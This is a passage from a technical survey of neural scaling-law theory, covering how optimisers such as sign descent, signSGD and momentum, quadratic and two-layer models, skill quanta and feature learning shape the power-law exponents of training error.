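Under gradient descent, the eigenvalue threshold between learned and unlearned directions is about 1/(2ηt). An optimiser that lowers this threshold faster than 1/t can give the learning curve a larger exponent on the same problem. An optimiser can also learn directions in an order other than largest eigenvalue first.

*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) gives an example of the second kind. Its model predicts the next word from the current one and is trained with squared loss. It has one weight for each possible pair of words, and the best value for that weight is the probability that the second word follows the first. Each weight is a separate direction, whose eigenvalue is the frequency of the first word. In natural text, the k-th most common word has a frequency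 roughly proportional to 1/k (Zipf's law). If the sorted probabilities of the next word follow the same law after every word, then a = b = 1.

The sum of 1/k over a vocabulary of d words grows as log d, so every tenfold range of word ranks holds about the same share of the error. Gradient descent with the step size 1/λ₁ has learned the words up to about rank 2t after t steps. The remaining fraction of the initial error is therefore about

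1 − log(2t)/log d.

Here the error falls linearly with the logarithm of time, not as a power law. Reducing it to a fraction ε of its initial value takes ½·d^(1−ε) steps, where d is the number of words. With 32,000 words, reducing the error to 10% of its initial value takes about 5,700 steps.

Sign descent moves every weight by the same fixed amount at each step, in the direction that reduces the loss. The weights for rare words therefore move as fast as those for common words, and the weights with the smallest optimal values reach them first. Each weight then keeps jumping back and forth around its optimal value, so the step size has to suit the length of the run. With a well-chosen step size, the number of steps needed grows only as √d. For 32,000 words, the limiting formula gives about 210 steps to reduce the error by 90%.

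Sign descent can also be worse. The table gives the approximate number of steps each method needs to reduce the error to 10% of its initial value with 32,000 words.

| Word frequencies | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/k | 5,700 | 210 |
| Proportional to 1/k² | 15 | 260 |

When the frequency of the k-th most common word is proportional to 1/k², a few common words account for most of the error, and gradient descent learns them almost at once. The number of steps it needs therefore doesn't grow with the vocabulary size d, whereas sign descent's still grows as √d.

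Kunstner and Bach also trained the model on real word pairs from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The step counts for both methods grew with vocabulary size about as predicted, although the constants were fitted. The experiment measures training error and uses the whole data set at every step, so the results don't show the effects of sampling noise or overfitting.

### Sign-based steps with random features

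In the word-pair model, each weight corresponds to one direction. Random mixing removes this correspondence, and sign descent again learns strong directions faster than weak ones. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) analyses this case for signSGD, which is sign descent with one example per step.

SignSGD speeds up as the loss falls. Ordinary gradients shrink with the prediction errors, but signs don't, so learning along each direction is faster by a factor of about 1/√E. If the loss falls as t^(−p), the effective training time grows as the sum of t^(p/2) over all steps, or as t^(1+p/2). The loss of the aligned part is this effective time to the power −s, so

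p = s(1 + p/2), which gives p = 2s/(2 − s).

For s = 1/2, the exponent in time rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The formula holds for s below 2.

Because the step length is fixed, the noise no longer fades as the model improves. For a above 1, the noise adds a constant error of about η²N, so wider models need smaller steps. On hard tasks, these smaller steps exactly cancel the gain. Reducing the noise to the floor of N^(−(b−1)) requires η to shrink as N^(−b/2), and the number of steps then again grows as N^a. With constant step sizes, signSGD and SGD have the same compute exponent throughout Phases I and II.

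In Phase III and most of Phase IV, signSGD has a larger exponent than ordinary SGD, because SGD noise limits ordinary SGD there. For a = 2 and b of at least 5, the exponent is 0.75 for SGD and 0.80 for signSGD. With a million times more compute, SGD reduces the loss by a factor of about 32,000 and signSGD by about 63,000.

A decaying step size extends the advantage to some hard tasks. Kim and colleagues prove that a warmup-stable-decay schedule gives a better compute exponent when a > 1 and b < a + (a − 1)/(2a − 1). For a = 2 and b = 1.5, the exponent is at least 0.19, compared with 0.17 for SGD. No schedule of this kind improves SGD's exponent in Phases I and II.

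Most developers train language models with Adam, which rescales its steps by recent gradient sizes. Kim and colleagues conjecture that Adam follows the same law as signSGD if it averages those sizes over a long enough period. Their argument is heuristic, but the exponents in their simulations of Adam match the formulas well.

### Momentum that grows with the problem

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. If that fraction is 0.9, each gradient eventually contributes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times its original step. Over a long run, momentum therefore acts much like a step size ten times as large. The threshold for learned directions still falls as 1/t, so momentum changes the constant in front of the power law but not the exponent.

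*Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) confirms this for SGD with ordinary momentum in the random-feature model. The paper then adapts Nesterov acceleration, a form of momentum with a changing balance between old and new gradients, by setting that balance according to the model size and the spectrum. This improves the exponents for both training time and compute over a broad range of a and b. Kim and colleagues say the improvement occurs when a is above 1. Paquette, a co-author of the momentum study, concludes more generally that momentum changes a scaling law only if its settings suit the problem.

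The method also had better loss exponents than SGD in large text experiments with LSTMs, an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time. The advantage therefore extends beyond linear models, though SGD is a weaker baseline for language models than Adam.

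## How do sudden steps in quadratic models add up to a smooth curve?

In a linear model, gradient descent makes progress along every direction from the start, although at very different speeds. In a quadratic model with small initial weights, the output along a direction hardly changes for a long time and then quickly reaches its best value. Many of these sudden steps can still add up to a smooth power law if their timing and sizes are suitably spread out.

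### One squared weight

The simplest quadratic model predicts u²x from an input x. Let w = u² be its slope, c the best slope (a positive number) and λ the average of x². Under gradient flow on half the mean squared error, u changes at the rate 2λu(c − w), so the slope obeys

dw/dt = 4λw(c − w).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows until it exhausts its resources. While w is small, it grows in proportion to its own size. Near c, the remaining gap shrinks exponentially. From an initial slope w₀, the solution is

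w(t) = c / (1 + (c/w₀ − 1)·e^(−4λct)),

and it reaches half of its final value at t = log(c/w₀ − 1)/(4λc). The table gives the times for λ = 1. The last row is the linear model, which predicts wx and starts from w = 0.

| Initial weight u | Best slope c | Time to 10% | Time to 50% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 22.8 |
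| Linear model | Any | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Making the initial weight a hundred times smaller doubles the length of the plateau, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 1.1 units of time. If u starts at exactly zero, it never moves.

In a quadratic model, unlike a linear one, the target also affects the speed of learning. The growth rate is proportional to λc, the covariance between the input and the outcome, which we can call the strength of the direction. Apart from the logarithm, the waiting time is inversely proportional to this strength.

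### Two-layer linear networks

The product model uvx behaves the same way. The difference u² − v² stays constant under gradient flow, so if u and v start equal, they stay equal, and their product follows the logistic curve at half the speed of the squared weight.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, extended this result to linear networks with two layers of weights, whose output is W₂W₁x for weight matrices W₁ and W₂. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so the training equations depend on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each linking one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with a certain strength.

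If the initial weights line up with these modes, each mode evolves separately along a logistic curve. A mode of strength c that starts at a small size ε takes about log(c/ε)/c units of time to learn. Random initial weights don't line up with the modes, so the modes compete for the same hidden units, which delays learning. In simulations with 32 input patterns and 1,000 outputs, the logistic curves were still a reasonable approximation for networks with small random initial weights. They also roughly matched a network with the S-shaped activation function tanh, but Saxe and colleagues expect that agreement to depend on the problem.

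The network learns strong correlations between inputs and outputs first, even though all its inputs have the same variance. A linear model trained on the same inputs would learn every direction at the same speed.

### How initial size selects the solution

With fewer examples than weights, the size of the initial weights also affects where training ends. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a model in which each slope is a difference of two squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². The slopes can then be negative. All uᵢ and vᵢ start at the same size ε, so every slope starts at zero without being stuck there. If gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, it is the one that minimises

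Σ q(wᵢ/ε²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so a large ε gives the fit whose slopes have the smallest sum of squares, as in a linear model. For large z, q(z) grows almost in proportion to |z|, so a small ε gives nearly the smallest sum of absolute values. Such fits are often sparse, meaning that most of their slopes are zero.

In the earlier example with inputs (2, 1) and outcome 5, the formula gives these final slopes:

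| Initial size ε | Final slopes |
|---|---|
| Very large | (2, 1) |
| 1 | (2.04, 0.92) |
| 0.1 | (2.42, 0.155) |
| 0.01 | (2.49, 0.016) |
| Limit of zero | (2.5, 0) |

Exponential growth produces the sparse solution. The first input is twice as large as the second, so u₁² grows at twice the exponential rate of u₂². At ε = 0.1, u₁² has grown 242-fold by the end of training, but u₂² has grown only by the square root of that, about 16-fold. The first slope therefore fits the example before the second becomes large.

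The sparse limit is harder to reach than the sum-of-squares limit. Suppose a model has 100 slopes, and the absolute values in the sparsest fit of this kind add up to 10. Starting at ε = 22 guarantees a sum of squares within 10% of the minimum. Woodworth and colleagues guarantee a sum of absolute values within 10% of the minimum only when ε is below about 4·10^(−44). They suggest that this is why the sparse limit has been difficult to show clearly in experiments.

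If the true solution is sparse, with only r of d slopes nonzero, gradient descent from a sufficiently small initialization needs about r·log d examples to predict well, while from a large initialization it needs a number proportional to d.

### Adding up the steps

With unlimited data, the initial size affects only the path of training. Suppose all directions have the same input variance and direction j has strength j^(−α). This direction contributes j^(−2α) to the initial error, because the error is the square of the missing slope. Gradient descent learns it at about time j^α, measured in units of the time needed to learn the strongest direction.

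By the same cutoff argument as for linear models, the error remaining at time t is the sum of j^(−2α) over all directions after the first t^(1/α), which is approximately

t^(−(2α−1)/α) / (2α − 1).

For α = 1, the strengths are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the exponent is 1. At time 10, the model has learned the first ten directions, and 5.8% of the initial error remains. At time 100, 0.6% remains.

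The cutoff, which was only an approximation for linear models, becomes exact for quadratic models as the initial size goes to zero, if we divide time by the logarithm of the inverse initial size. Each logistic curve then becomes a sharp step.

The inputs in this example have no preferred directions, so the power law comes entirely from the target. More generally, let the eigenvalues fall as k^(−a) and the error shares as k^(−b), as before. The strength of a direction is the square root of its eigenvalue times its error share, so it falls as k^(−(a+b)/2), and the error falls as time to the power

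−2(b − 1)/(a + b).

Setting a = 0 and b = 2α gives the formula for equal variances. When a = b, the exponent equals the source exponent s of the linear model.

The argument fails if α is below 1/2. The sum of j^(−2α) then has no finite limit, so the total error depends on the number of directions r, and most of it lies along the weakest ones. With α = 1/4 and 10,000 directions, learning the first ten removes only 2.5% of the error, compared with 94% for α = 1 and infinitely many directions. The remaining fraction at time t is about

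1 − (t/r^α)^((1−2α)/α),

which is 1 − (t/10)² in this case. The error stays near its initial value for a while and then falls to zero at t = 10. On log-log axes, this curve bends downward throughout and has no straight section.

### Networks with squared activations

In this argument, the directions are already separate, but the hidden units of a neural network have to learn them, and several units may move towards the same direction. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues proved in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) that the sum of steps still describes the error in one such case. Their target is a weighted sum of r terms (θⱼ·x)² − 1, with weights proportional to j^(−α). The input x has d independent Gaussian components of equal variance. The directions θⱼ are mutually perpendicular, and their number r grows more slowly than d. Each hidden unit in the trained network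 also squares a weighted sum of the inputs.

A random starting direction in d dimensions has a squared overlap of about 1/d with any given target direction. This overlap plays the role of the initial size, so the plateaus have a length proportional to log d. In the limit of large d and in rescaled time, the network's alignment with direction j jumps from 0 to 1 at time j^α. For α above 1/2, the error is, up to constant factors,

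t^(−(2α−1)/α) + N^(−(2α−1)),

where N is the number of hidden units. The second term is the error in the directions that a network of this width has no room for. The theorem keeps N fixed while d grows.

Because the hidden units influence one another, the proof tracks a matrix of overlaps, which obeys a matrix version of the logistic equation. Under this equation, a matrix that starts larger than another stays larger. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore place the random initial matrix between two diagonal ones, for which each direction follows its own logistic curve. As d grows, the two bounds converge to the same steps.

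When α is below 1/2, reaching a small error requires learning a fixed share of the directions, so the network needs a width proportional to r and a training time of order r·log d. In this case, the error follows the bent curve instead of a power law.

These results describe gradient flow with unlimited data. The paper proves the same laws for a modified version of one-pass SGD, which adjusts the weight vectors after each step to keep them perpendicular and of unit length, then sets their sizes in a final fitting stage on new examples. If α is above 1/2, this procedure needs about d examples, ignoring powers of log d. If α is below 1/2, the bound on the number of examples is about d·r^(1+α), which Ben Arous and colleagues suspect is too high by a factor of r^α.

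They conjecture that ordinary SGD obeys the same laws. In a simulation with 3,200 input dimensions, 2,400 target directions and α = 1, ordinary SGD produced a power-law curve.

### Activations of higher order

The steps become sharper when the activation has no quadratic part. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, studied symmetric activations whose expansion in Hermite polynomials starts at degree 4 or higher. (Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs.) Suppose the activation is the fourth Hermite polynomial, and let m be the squared overlap between a hidden unit and a target direction of strength c. While m is small,

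dm/dt ≈ 8cm², so m(t) ≈ 1/(1/m(0) − 8ct).

The growth rate here is proportional to m², rather than to m as with a squared activation, so growth is even slower at first and more abrupt later. With 1,000 input dimensions, a typical initial overlap is 0.001, and a direction of strength 1 takes about 125 units of time to learn. After 90% of that time, the overlap is still 0.01. In general, if the lowest degree in the expansion is k, the wait is proportional to d^(k/2−1)/c instead of (log d)/c.

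Both waiting times are inversely proportional to c, so the total error has the same exponent even though the individual learning curves have a different shape. For strengths j^(−α) with α above 1/2, Ren and colleagues proved that the error again falls as t^(−(2α−1)/α) until it reaches a floor of about N^(−(2α−1)), up to logarithmic factors.

The theorem covers one-pass SGD that trains both layers together in a single phase. Each hidden unit's output weight is the squared length of its input weights. This length stays tiny until the unit has aligned with a direction, so the units hardly affect one another while they are aligning. Once aligned, a unit grows and removes the corresponding part of the error. The gradient then no longer pulls the remaining units towards that direction.

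The order in which the network learns directions depends partly on chance, because it can learn a weak direction before a slightly stronger one if the weak one happens to overlap more with the initial weights. A network of width about r·log r is enough to learn r directions. The proof also requires very small initial weights and an input dimension larger than a high power of r.

Measured in examples instead of training time, the exponent is smaller. Weak directions grow so slowly that gradient noise can swamp them, so the step size must shrink in proportion to the weakest strength that the network is to learn. Learning the first j directions then takes a number of examples proportional to j^(2α), and the error falls with the number of examples n as

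n^(−(2α−1)/(2α)).

For α = 1, the exponent is 1 in training time but 1/2 in examples. Since b = 2α, the exponent in examples is (b − 1)/b, the same as for linear regression with noisy outcomes and a tuned step size.

Ren and colleagues also simulated gradient descent without sampling noise for α = 0.8, with 1,024 directions in 2,048 dimensions. The theory predicts that the lowest loss for a given amount of compute falls with an exponent of 1/3. The measured slope was slightly steeper, and they attribute the difference to the finite number of directions. The simulation used far too many directions for the theorem to apply, which suggests that the law holds beyond the cases covered by the proof.

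### One quadratic form for many architectures

Few practical networks square their inputs, but Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Quadratic Forms* that many of them behave as quadratic models near the start of training if their initial weights are small. The argument relies on a symmetry. A layer consists of units, such as the hidden units of a simple network, attention heads or convolution channels, and swapping two of them along with all their weights doesn't change the network's output.

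Consider a network that adds up the terms vᵢ·tanh(uᵢ·x), and expand its output in powers of the weights. If all the weights of a unit are zero, a small change in any one of them has no effect, because vᵢ multiplies a function that is zero at uᵢ = 0. The expansion therefore has no linear terms. It also has no products of weights from different units, because this property holds whatever the other units are doing. The lowest remaining terms are quadratic in the weights of a single unit, and by symmetry they have the same form for every unit:

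f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σᵢ wᵢᵀA(x)wᵢ.

Here f₀(x) is the output when all weights are zero, wᵢ lists all the weights of unit i, and A(x) is a matrix that depends on the architecture and the input. For the tanh network, the sum is proportional to Σ vᵢ(uᵢ·x), the two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues. For an attention layer, the sum contains only the value and output weights. The query and key weights, which determine how much attention each token receives, first appear in fourth-order terms.

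The training of a quadratic form depends on the weights only through the sum of wᵢwᵢᵀ over all units, a matrix whose size doesn't grow with the width. If the matrices A(x) for different inputs share the same eigenvectors, the equations simplify further. Let zₖ be the size of the weights along the k-th shared eigenvector. Then

dzₖ/dt = zₖ·(rₖ − Σⱼ Cₖⱼzⱼ).

This is the Lotka–Volterra equation, which ecologists use to model competing species. The growth rate rₖ measures how well feature k correlates with the outcome, and Cₖⱼ measures how much features k and j overlap on the training data. When the overlap is positive, learning feature j removes part of the error that feature k could have explained, so feature k grows more slowly.

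For example, suppose two features have growth rates 1 and 0.5, with C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1. If time is measured in units of log(1/ε), where ε is now the initial value of each zₖ, the strong feature rises at time 1. Without overlap (C₁₂ = 0), the weak one rises at time 2. If C₁₂ is 0.3, the weak feature's growth rate drops to 0.2 once the strong feature has risen, so it rises at time 3.5. If C₁₂ is 0.6, its growth rate becomes negative at that point, and it never rises.

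When the features don't overlap, each zₖ follows a logistic curve that rises at time log(1/ε)/rₖ. If the growth rates fall as k^(−g) and the error shares as k^(−b), then in the limit of small ε the error falls as rescaled time to the power −(b − 1)/g. Ziyin and colleagues apply this law only to training time, not to model size or the amount of data.

To test the approximation, they trained small tanh, convolutional and attention networks alongside their quadratic forms. With an initial weight scale of 0.01, the curves agreed almost exactly under gradient descent, momentum and Adam, but at 0.2 the curves visibly separated. Even a small initial scale doesn't guarantee agreement for a whole run. In another test with a scale of 0.001, a tanh network and its quadratic form matched for about the first 100 of 2,000 steps and then diverged.

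One test of the power law used a network whose 64 hidden units each received a different feature, a cosine wave of frequency k and amplitude k^(−θ). The target was a sum of cosine waves at the same frequencies, with amplitudes k^(−1.5). The growth rates then fall as k^(−(θ+1.5)) and the error shares as k^(−3), so the predicted exponent is 2/(θ + 1.5). For θ = 0, 0.5 and 1, this gives 1.33, 1.00 and 0.80. The measured training-error curves followed these slopes but were slightly too steep because the initial weights were not infinitely small. A weak feature also has a smaller final size, so it has less far to grow and rises a little earlier than its growth rate alone implies.

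An ordinary tanh network with 256 hidden units, trained on the raw input x, did not follow a power law. The quadratic form offers a likely explanation. With small weights, a tanh network is almost linear in its input, so on a single raw number it can represent little more than a straight line and doesn't start with a long list of features of decreasing strength. The experiment with prepared features confirms how the steps add up, but it gives no evidence that networks create such a list from real data. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes power-law spectra instead of predicting them. It also excludes activations that are not smooth at zero, such as ReLU, and doesn't cover bias terms or normalisation layers without extra treatment.

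### Skills learned in discrete units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues arrived at a similar sum in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), without deriving the steps from gradient descent. They assume prediction depends on a long list of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. The k-th most useful quantum matters for a share of examples proportional to k^(−(1+γ)), and learning it reduces the loss on those examples by a fixed amount. Once a model has learned the first n quanta, the excess loss is proportional to n^(−γ).

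The exponents for different resources follow from what limits n:

- If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the exponent is γ.
- If a quantum requires a minimum number of relevant examples, n grows as the number of examples to the power 1/(1 + γ), and the exponent is γ/(1 + γ).
- If the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the exponent in training steps is also γ/(1 + γ).

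Michaud and colleagues built a task with this structure. Each input contains a label for one of 500 subtasks and a string of 100 bits. The correct answer is whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even, and each subtask uses a different set of three. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with γ = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss fell smoothly. Larger networks and networks trained on more data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

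*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) supplied the missing training dynamics. Its quadratic model has a ready-made function that computes the answer to each subtask, and it multiplies each function by a product of two weights. Each product follows a logistic curve at a rate proportional to the subtask's frequency. The model gives the same exponents as the quantum argument, and an exponent of γ/(γ + 2) for compute. With the best split of compute between model size and training time, training ends just as the model learns the last subtask it has room for, as in the linear model of adjustable width.

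A real network has to discover the functions first. Nam and colleagues account for this by slowing the model down by a constant factor. They fitted this factor to a two-layer network trained on a single subtask and got 22. With no further adjustment, the model predicted when a network trained on five subtasks would learn each of them. This is stronger evidence than a matching exponent because it predicts the timing of individual steps. But the task was designed to consist of separate skills.

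For other data, the quantum model predicts that if the measured exponent for model size is γ, the measured exponent for data should be γ/(1 + γ). The refitted Chinchilla law has 0.35 for model size, which implies 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is 0.37. The data exponents are also above the predicted value in the original Chinchilla fit, the two other language-model fits and the fit for biological cells described earlier. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantum model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps too. It proposes the Domino model, in which the exponents for steps and model size are equal, and argues that equal exponents match published results better, though it doesn't present this model as a full description either.

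*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) instead uses quanta to motivate a formula in which model size and the amount of distinct data jointly limit the number of learned skills. In such a formula, the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct data is available.

### Can a smooth curve reveal steps?

You can't tell from the exponent of the total error whether the parts improve in steps. In the task with 500 subtasks, a linear model with the same ready-made functions would have a = b = 1 + γ. Its source exponent is γ/(1 + γ), the same as when the parts improve in steps, although each part of its error decays exponentially from the start. Ziyin and colleagues point out that steps of suitable sizes at suitable times can add up to any decreasing curve.

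Visible plateaus would be better evidence, but they disappear early. For a squared weight with initial slope w₀, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/log(1/w₀) of the waiting time. When the strengths are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the gap between the j-th rise and the next is about 1/j of the waiting time. The rises therefore start to overlap once j exceeds log(1/w₀)/4.4, which is about 2 for w₀ = 10^(−4) and about 4 for w₀ = 10^(−8). Separating even 20 steps would require an initial slope of about 10^(−38). The steps also become smaller, since the j-th removes only about 1/j of the remaining error. We should therefore expect a smooth curve whether or not there are steps beneath it.

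Detecting steps requires splitting the error into the right parts. In the subtask experiment, the labels identify these parts. Language data has no such labels, and a part that mixes many skills would improve gradually even if the model learned each skill suddenly. An unsuitable measure can also make gradual progress look sudden. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row and the accuracy per token rises from 80% to 95%, the success rate jumps from 11% to 60%.

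Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens for Pythia models of increasing size, using about 10 million tokens of test text. The loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at a particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. If each token depended on a single quantum, the losses should fall into two groups, before and after learning, but the measured distribution did not have two peaks.

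"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" explains gradual improvement on individual tokens by proposing that most tokens depend on many quanta, or discrete skills, at once. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a model without discrete skills would also improve gradually. To find the quanta directly, the paper groups tokens on which a model's loss has similar gradients. The group sizes roughly follow a power law consistent with the measured scaling exponent, though the paper describes this result as tentative.

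## Can feature learning make the error fall at a faster power?

In a fixed-feature model, each direction keeps the same learning speed throughout training, and the error falls with exponent s = (b − 1)/a. Feature learning changes these speeds during training. In solvable models, this raises the exponent on hard tasks, where s is below 1, but speeds up easy tasks by only a constant factor.

### A linear network with adaptable features

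*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2025) adds a trainable layer to the random-feature model. The new model forms N fixed random mixtures of the input, multiplies them by an N × N matrix that starts as the identity, and outputs a weighted sum of the results as its prediction. SGD trains the matrix and the output weights on noiseless outcomes. A constant ρ sets how fast the matrix learns, and at ρ = 0 the features stay fixed. The random mixing never changes for any ρ, so the model can learn at most N directions. If training could change the mixing freely, even a single feature could fit any linear target, and the error would not depend on model size.

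In a very wide model without gradient noise, the weight error along direction k approximately obeys

dδₖ/dt = −M(t)λₖδₖ,

where M(t) is the size of the tangent kernel relative to its initial size. In the product model uvx, the kernel (u² + v²)xx′ grows with the weights, and the same happens here. The growth rate is proportional to the covariance between the target and the remaining error,

R(t) = Σ λₖwₖδₖ(t),

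where wₖ is the best weight along direction k. Apart from constants, M(t) is 1 plus ρ times the integral of R from 0 to t.

All directions speed up by the same factor M. Training for time t therefore has the same effect as training fixed features for an effective time τ, the integral of M. R is the sum of k^(−b)·exp(−τk^(−a)), so it falls as τ^(−s), like the excess error. Now suppose that R falls as t^(−p), with p below 1. Then M grows as t^(1−p) and τ as t^(2−p), so R must fall as t^(−s(2−p)). The two exponents for R have to agree, so p = s(2 − p), which gives

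p = 2s/(1 + s).

This is below 1 exactly when s is below 1. For a = b = 2, the exponent rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and for very hard tasks it nearly doubles. No weights of finite norm are optimal for a hard task, so the weights keep growing, and the kernel grows with them. On an easy task, the integral of R stays finite and M levels off, so the exponent stays at s and feature learning only lowers the constant in front of the power law.

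This argument isn't a proof, because it leaves out a part of the kernel that grows only along the target. Bordelon and colleagues estimate that this part is too weak to affect the exponent. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) has since proved the same exponent for ordinary two-layer linear networks under gradient flow.

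If the features adapt slowly, the new exponent appears late, at about t = ρ^(−1/(1−p)). For ρ = 0.1, this is about 1,000 when s is 0.5 and about 10^19 when s is 0.9, though in the latter case the exponent would only rise from 0.90 to 0.95.

The gain also requires training both layers. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (Worschech and Rosenow, 2025) trains only the first layer of a two-layer network. With a linear activation, the output is linear in the trained weights, so the kernel stays constant and the exponent is still s.

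### Larger models for the same compute

Feature learning doesn't lower the floor set by the model's width, which is still N^(−as) on hard tasks. Balancing this floor against t^(−p), with compute C = N·t, gives

N = C^(2/(a+b+1)) and a loss of C^(−2(b−1)/(a+b+1)).

With fixed features, the best width on hard tasks grows as C^(1/(a+1)), whatever the target. With feature learning, it also depends on b and grows faster with compute, because training needs fewer steps to reach the floor. For a = b = 2, with a thousand times more compute, the best model is 16 times as wide and trained for 63 times as many steps, and its loss is 16 times lower. With fixed features, these factors are 10, 100 and 10. On easy tasks, feature learning doesn't change the best split of compute between width and steps.

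### Tests on nonlinear networks

The theory needs only the spectrum of the network's initial kernel and the target's error shares, so it can predict an exponent before training starts. Bordelon and colleagues tested it on networks with nonlinear activations by comparing the loss curves with lines of the predicted slope. They did not list fitted exponents.

| Task | s from the initial kernel | Predicted exponent | Observed curve |
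|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of waves on a circle | 0.10 to 1.50 | 0.18 to 1.50 | Close to the prediction |
| MNIST-1M (handwritten digits) | 0.30 | 0.46 | Close to the prediction |
| CIFAR-5M (small photos) | 0.075 | 0.14 | Close at first, then steeper |

The networks for the circle tasks had four layers with 512 hidden units per layer. In one series of experiments, the researchers kept the ReLU activation and changed how fast the target's waves shrink with frequency. In another, they kept the target and raised the ReLU activation to different powers, which changes a. The curves had the predicted slopes in both series, including on easy tasks, where feature learning left the exponent unchanged. This is good evidence for the dividing line at s = 1, at least for tasks whose directions are simple waves.

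The image tasks used convolutional networks and enlarged versions of two standard image sets, so training could run for a long time without repeating images. On CIFAR-5M, networks with strong feature learning eventually improved faster than the theory allows.

The paper also includes a small test in which a four-layer transformer learned to predict text under SGD. The exponent roughly doubled with stronger feature learning, and the theory's prediction fitted "somewhat well" early in training. This evidence is weaker because s was estimated from another loss curve rather than from a kernel, and the fit used the total cross-entropy without subtracting a floor.

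Since 2s/(1 + s) increases with s, an architecture that learns faster with fixed features should also learn faster when its features adapt. Bordelon and colleagues therefore suggest that fixed-feature calculations, which take little compute, could help researchers choose between architectures, though they say this prediction needs more testing.

### Squared weights under noisy SGD

Ding and colleagues study a quadratic model that predicts the sum of vₖ²xₖ, trained by one-pass SGD on noisy outcomes. Each direction in the model has its own speed-up. Their proof splits training into two stages.

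During adaptation, the step size stays constant. The weights along the first D directions come within a quarter of their best values, while the weights along later directions stay below one and a half times their best values. The step size and the length of the stage determine D, so nobody has to choose the directions.

The step size shrinks during estimation. The first D weights are close to their best values vₖ*, so a small change in vₖ changes the slope by about 2vₖ* times as much. The model therefore behaves like a linear model with inputs vₖ*xₖ, whose variances are λₖ(vₖ*)². This variance is the strength of direction k, and it falls as k^(−(a+b)/2).

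Squaring the weights has thus changed the spectrum exponent from a to (a + b)/2. Putting this into the formula for s gives the same exponent as for noiseless gradient flow from small weights, but now in the number of examples, so the error falls as

n^(−2(b−1)/(a+b)).

If a is above b, the best slopes, k^((a−b)/2), increase with k, so the model learns weak directions faster. The exponent is then larger than (b − 1)/a, the best exponent one-pass SGD can achieve in a linear model. For a = 2.5 and b = 1.5, it rises from 0.20 to 0.25. If b is at least a, label noise limits both models to the exponent (b − 1)/b, and squaring the weights does not improve it.

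These rates are upper bounds on the error, up to logarithmic factors, and hold with probability at least 0.95. Ding and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for their algorithm. In the proof, they assume independent Gaussian inputs, each with its own weight, and best slopes that are never negative.

### One target in three models

For a target with a = 3 and b = 2, s is 1/3. In all three models, the error left after learning the first K directions is about 1/K, so the exponent depends only on how fast K grows.

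| Model | Speed along direction k | Directions learned by time t | Error exponent | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | k^(−3) | t^(1/3) | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Squared weights | k^(−2.5) | t^(2/5) | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Two-layer network | K·k^(−3) | t^(1/2) | 0.50 | 0.33 |

With a hundred times more training, the error falls by a factor of 4.6 with fixed features, 6.3 with squared weights and 10 in the two-layer network.

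The best slope along direction k is k^(1/2). In the model with squared weights, each direction speeds up in proportion to its own slope, so the speed changes from k^(−3) to k^(−2.5). In the two-layer network, every direction speeds up in proportion to the norm of all the slopes learned so far. The squares of the first K slopes add up to about K²/2, so their norm is proportional to K, which is much larger than the slope K^(1/2) along direction K alone. The network therefore learns the next direction at a speed of about K·K^(−3) = K^(−2), and learning K directions takes time of order K².

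The exponents 0.40 and 0.50 apply to different conditions. Ding and colleagues prove the 0.40 exponent for SGD with noisy outcomes and finite steps, and their simulations of this target agree with it. The 0.50 exponent is for noiseless gradient flow.

Finite steps also reduce the advantage of the two-layer network. Its shared factor speeds up the strongest direction too, and training is stable only while the step size times the largest kernel eigenvalue is below 2. In a long enough run, the step size has to shrink as the kernel grows, which cancels the gain per step. A fixed-feature model with the largest stable step size would then have the same exponent in steps. The larger exponent can appear only while the step size is well below the stability limit. The same restriction applies to the compute law because compute is also measured in steps. Squared weights avoid this problem because the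 speed along their strongest direction settles at a constant.

### Does depth help further?

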